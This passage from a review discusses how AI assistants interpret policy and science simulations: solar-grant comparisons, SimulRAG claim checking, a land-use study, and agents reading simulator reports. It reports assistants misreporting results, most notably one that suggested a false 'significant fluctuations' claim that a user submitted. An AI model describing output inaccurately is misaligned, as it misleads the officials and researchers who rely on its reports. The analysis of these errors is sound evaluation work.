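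An official might connect such an assistant to the Irish solar model and ask how many more farms would install panels if the grant rose from 40% to 60%. The assistant should run the model twice, changing only the grant, and report the difference. It might instead take two results from the published study, 3,094 farms with a 40% grant and 3,479 with a 60% grant, and report that the larger grant adds 385 farms. Both totals are correct simulation output, but the second policy also has a higher loan rate and a higher price for exported electricity, so the difference is not the effect of the grant alone.

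The assistant could also mistake the more generous policy's average cost, €7,135 per farm with panels, for the cost of persuading one more farm to install them. Public spending rises by €8.6 million between the two policies, or about €22,500 for each additional farm.

Kleiman and colleagues argue that the simulation makes the answers more reliable because the language model serves as an interpreter, "not as the source of truth". However, the paper reports no error rate with or without the simulation and leaves quantitative evaluation to future work. The argument is reasonable for the computation, but both errors in the solar example occur in other steps. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) makes a similar point about physics simulations, which can run to the end with undetected errors in a setup written by a language model.

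*SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) tested a related design. The system has a language model draft several answers and split them into single claims. It then checks the uncertain claims against a simulator of climate, influenza or traffic, if the simulator covers them. With GPT-4o and Claude models, the share of true claims was on average 16.3% higher than for the best of the comparison systems, which had the same simulators but did not check individual claims. Checking 45% of the claims raised the F1 score by 14.1 percentage points compared with using no simulator.

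The reference answers came from the same simulators, so these gains mainly show that the language models' answers became more faithful to the simulation. The influenza simulator could still predict real outbreaks incorrectly.

### Fluctuations that the data did not show

An assistant can also misdescribe a simulation that ran correctly. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of hybrid in a study of land use. Language models played a government body, lobby groups and other institutions, while simulated land users followed ordinary rules. One person with knowledge of land-use policy played a researcher advising the government. An AI assistant helped this person analyse the data and draft reports.

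The meat supply started low and grew steadily, but one report stated that it had shown "significant fluctuations observed over the years". The assistant had suggested this statement, and the user submitted it uncorrected. Zeng and colleagues explain that the language model could not see the plots, so it could have detected fluctuations only by calculating a measure such as the standard deviation.

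However, the standard deviation alone might not have prevented the error. A supply that rises from 60 to 70, 80, 90 and 100 has a standard deviation of about 14, and so does one that keeps jumping between 66 and 94. The yearly changes distinguish the two, because they are always +10 in the first case and alternate between +28 and −28 in the second. A program could compare the sentence with those changes, much as other programs compare narratives with SHAP values. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) describes another option, where a separate agent interprets the plots.

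In a run without the user, the language model playing the researcher made a different error by comparing the policy goals with averages over time. The rising series above averages 80, so the supply would seem to miss a goal of 95 even though its latest value is above 95.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the false statement may have had little influence on the simulated government. Their experiment had one user and was meant as an illustration, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often. The experiment also provides little evidence that the simulated government was realistic. In the final phase, the user recommended giving agriculture 70% of the budget, the environmental group objected, and the government allocated 45%. Zeng and colleagues liken this to compromises in real politics, but they did not compare the simulated decisions with real ones.

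### The right result in two files

A larger experiment, in chemistry, measured how often agents misreport a simulation's output. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required a water-chemistry simulator. The simulator wrote each result to a report, and the agents could also have it write the result to a separate file with more digits. When the report came as a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left it unopened in 42–60% of runs, and usually read their own file instead. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751, but GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own file, truncated it and chose 2.750.

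To rule out differences in the computation, the team stopped GPT-5.2's runs after the first successful simulation and continued each one in two ways. The model answered 71.2% of the questions correctly when the report was part of its input, compared with 61.8% when it had to open the report itself. Telling agents to answer from the report solved most of the problem, and those that had seen the right value then gave the right answer about 99% of the time. Telling them to round correctly did not help. The answer options often differed only in the last digit, so these errors would rarely matter for policy.

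Strong models can sometimes recognise when a simulation's errors matter. In *SIRIS* (2026), 13 models had to decide whether to accept recommendations based on simulations of computer systems. GPT-6 Astra scored 95% when the simulations contained errors and 34% without a simulation. Researchers can build a computer system and measure how it performs, but they can rarely check a policy simulation so directly.
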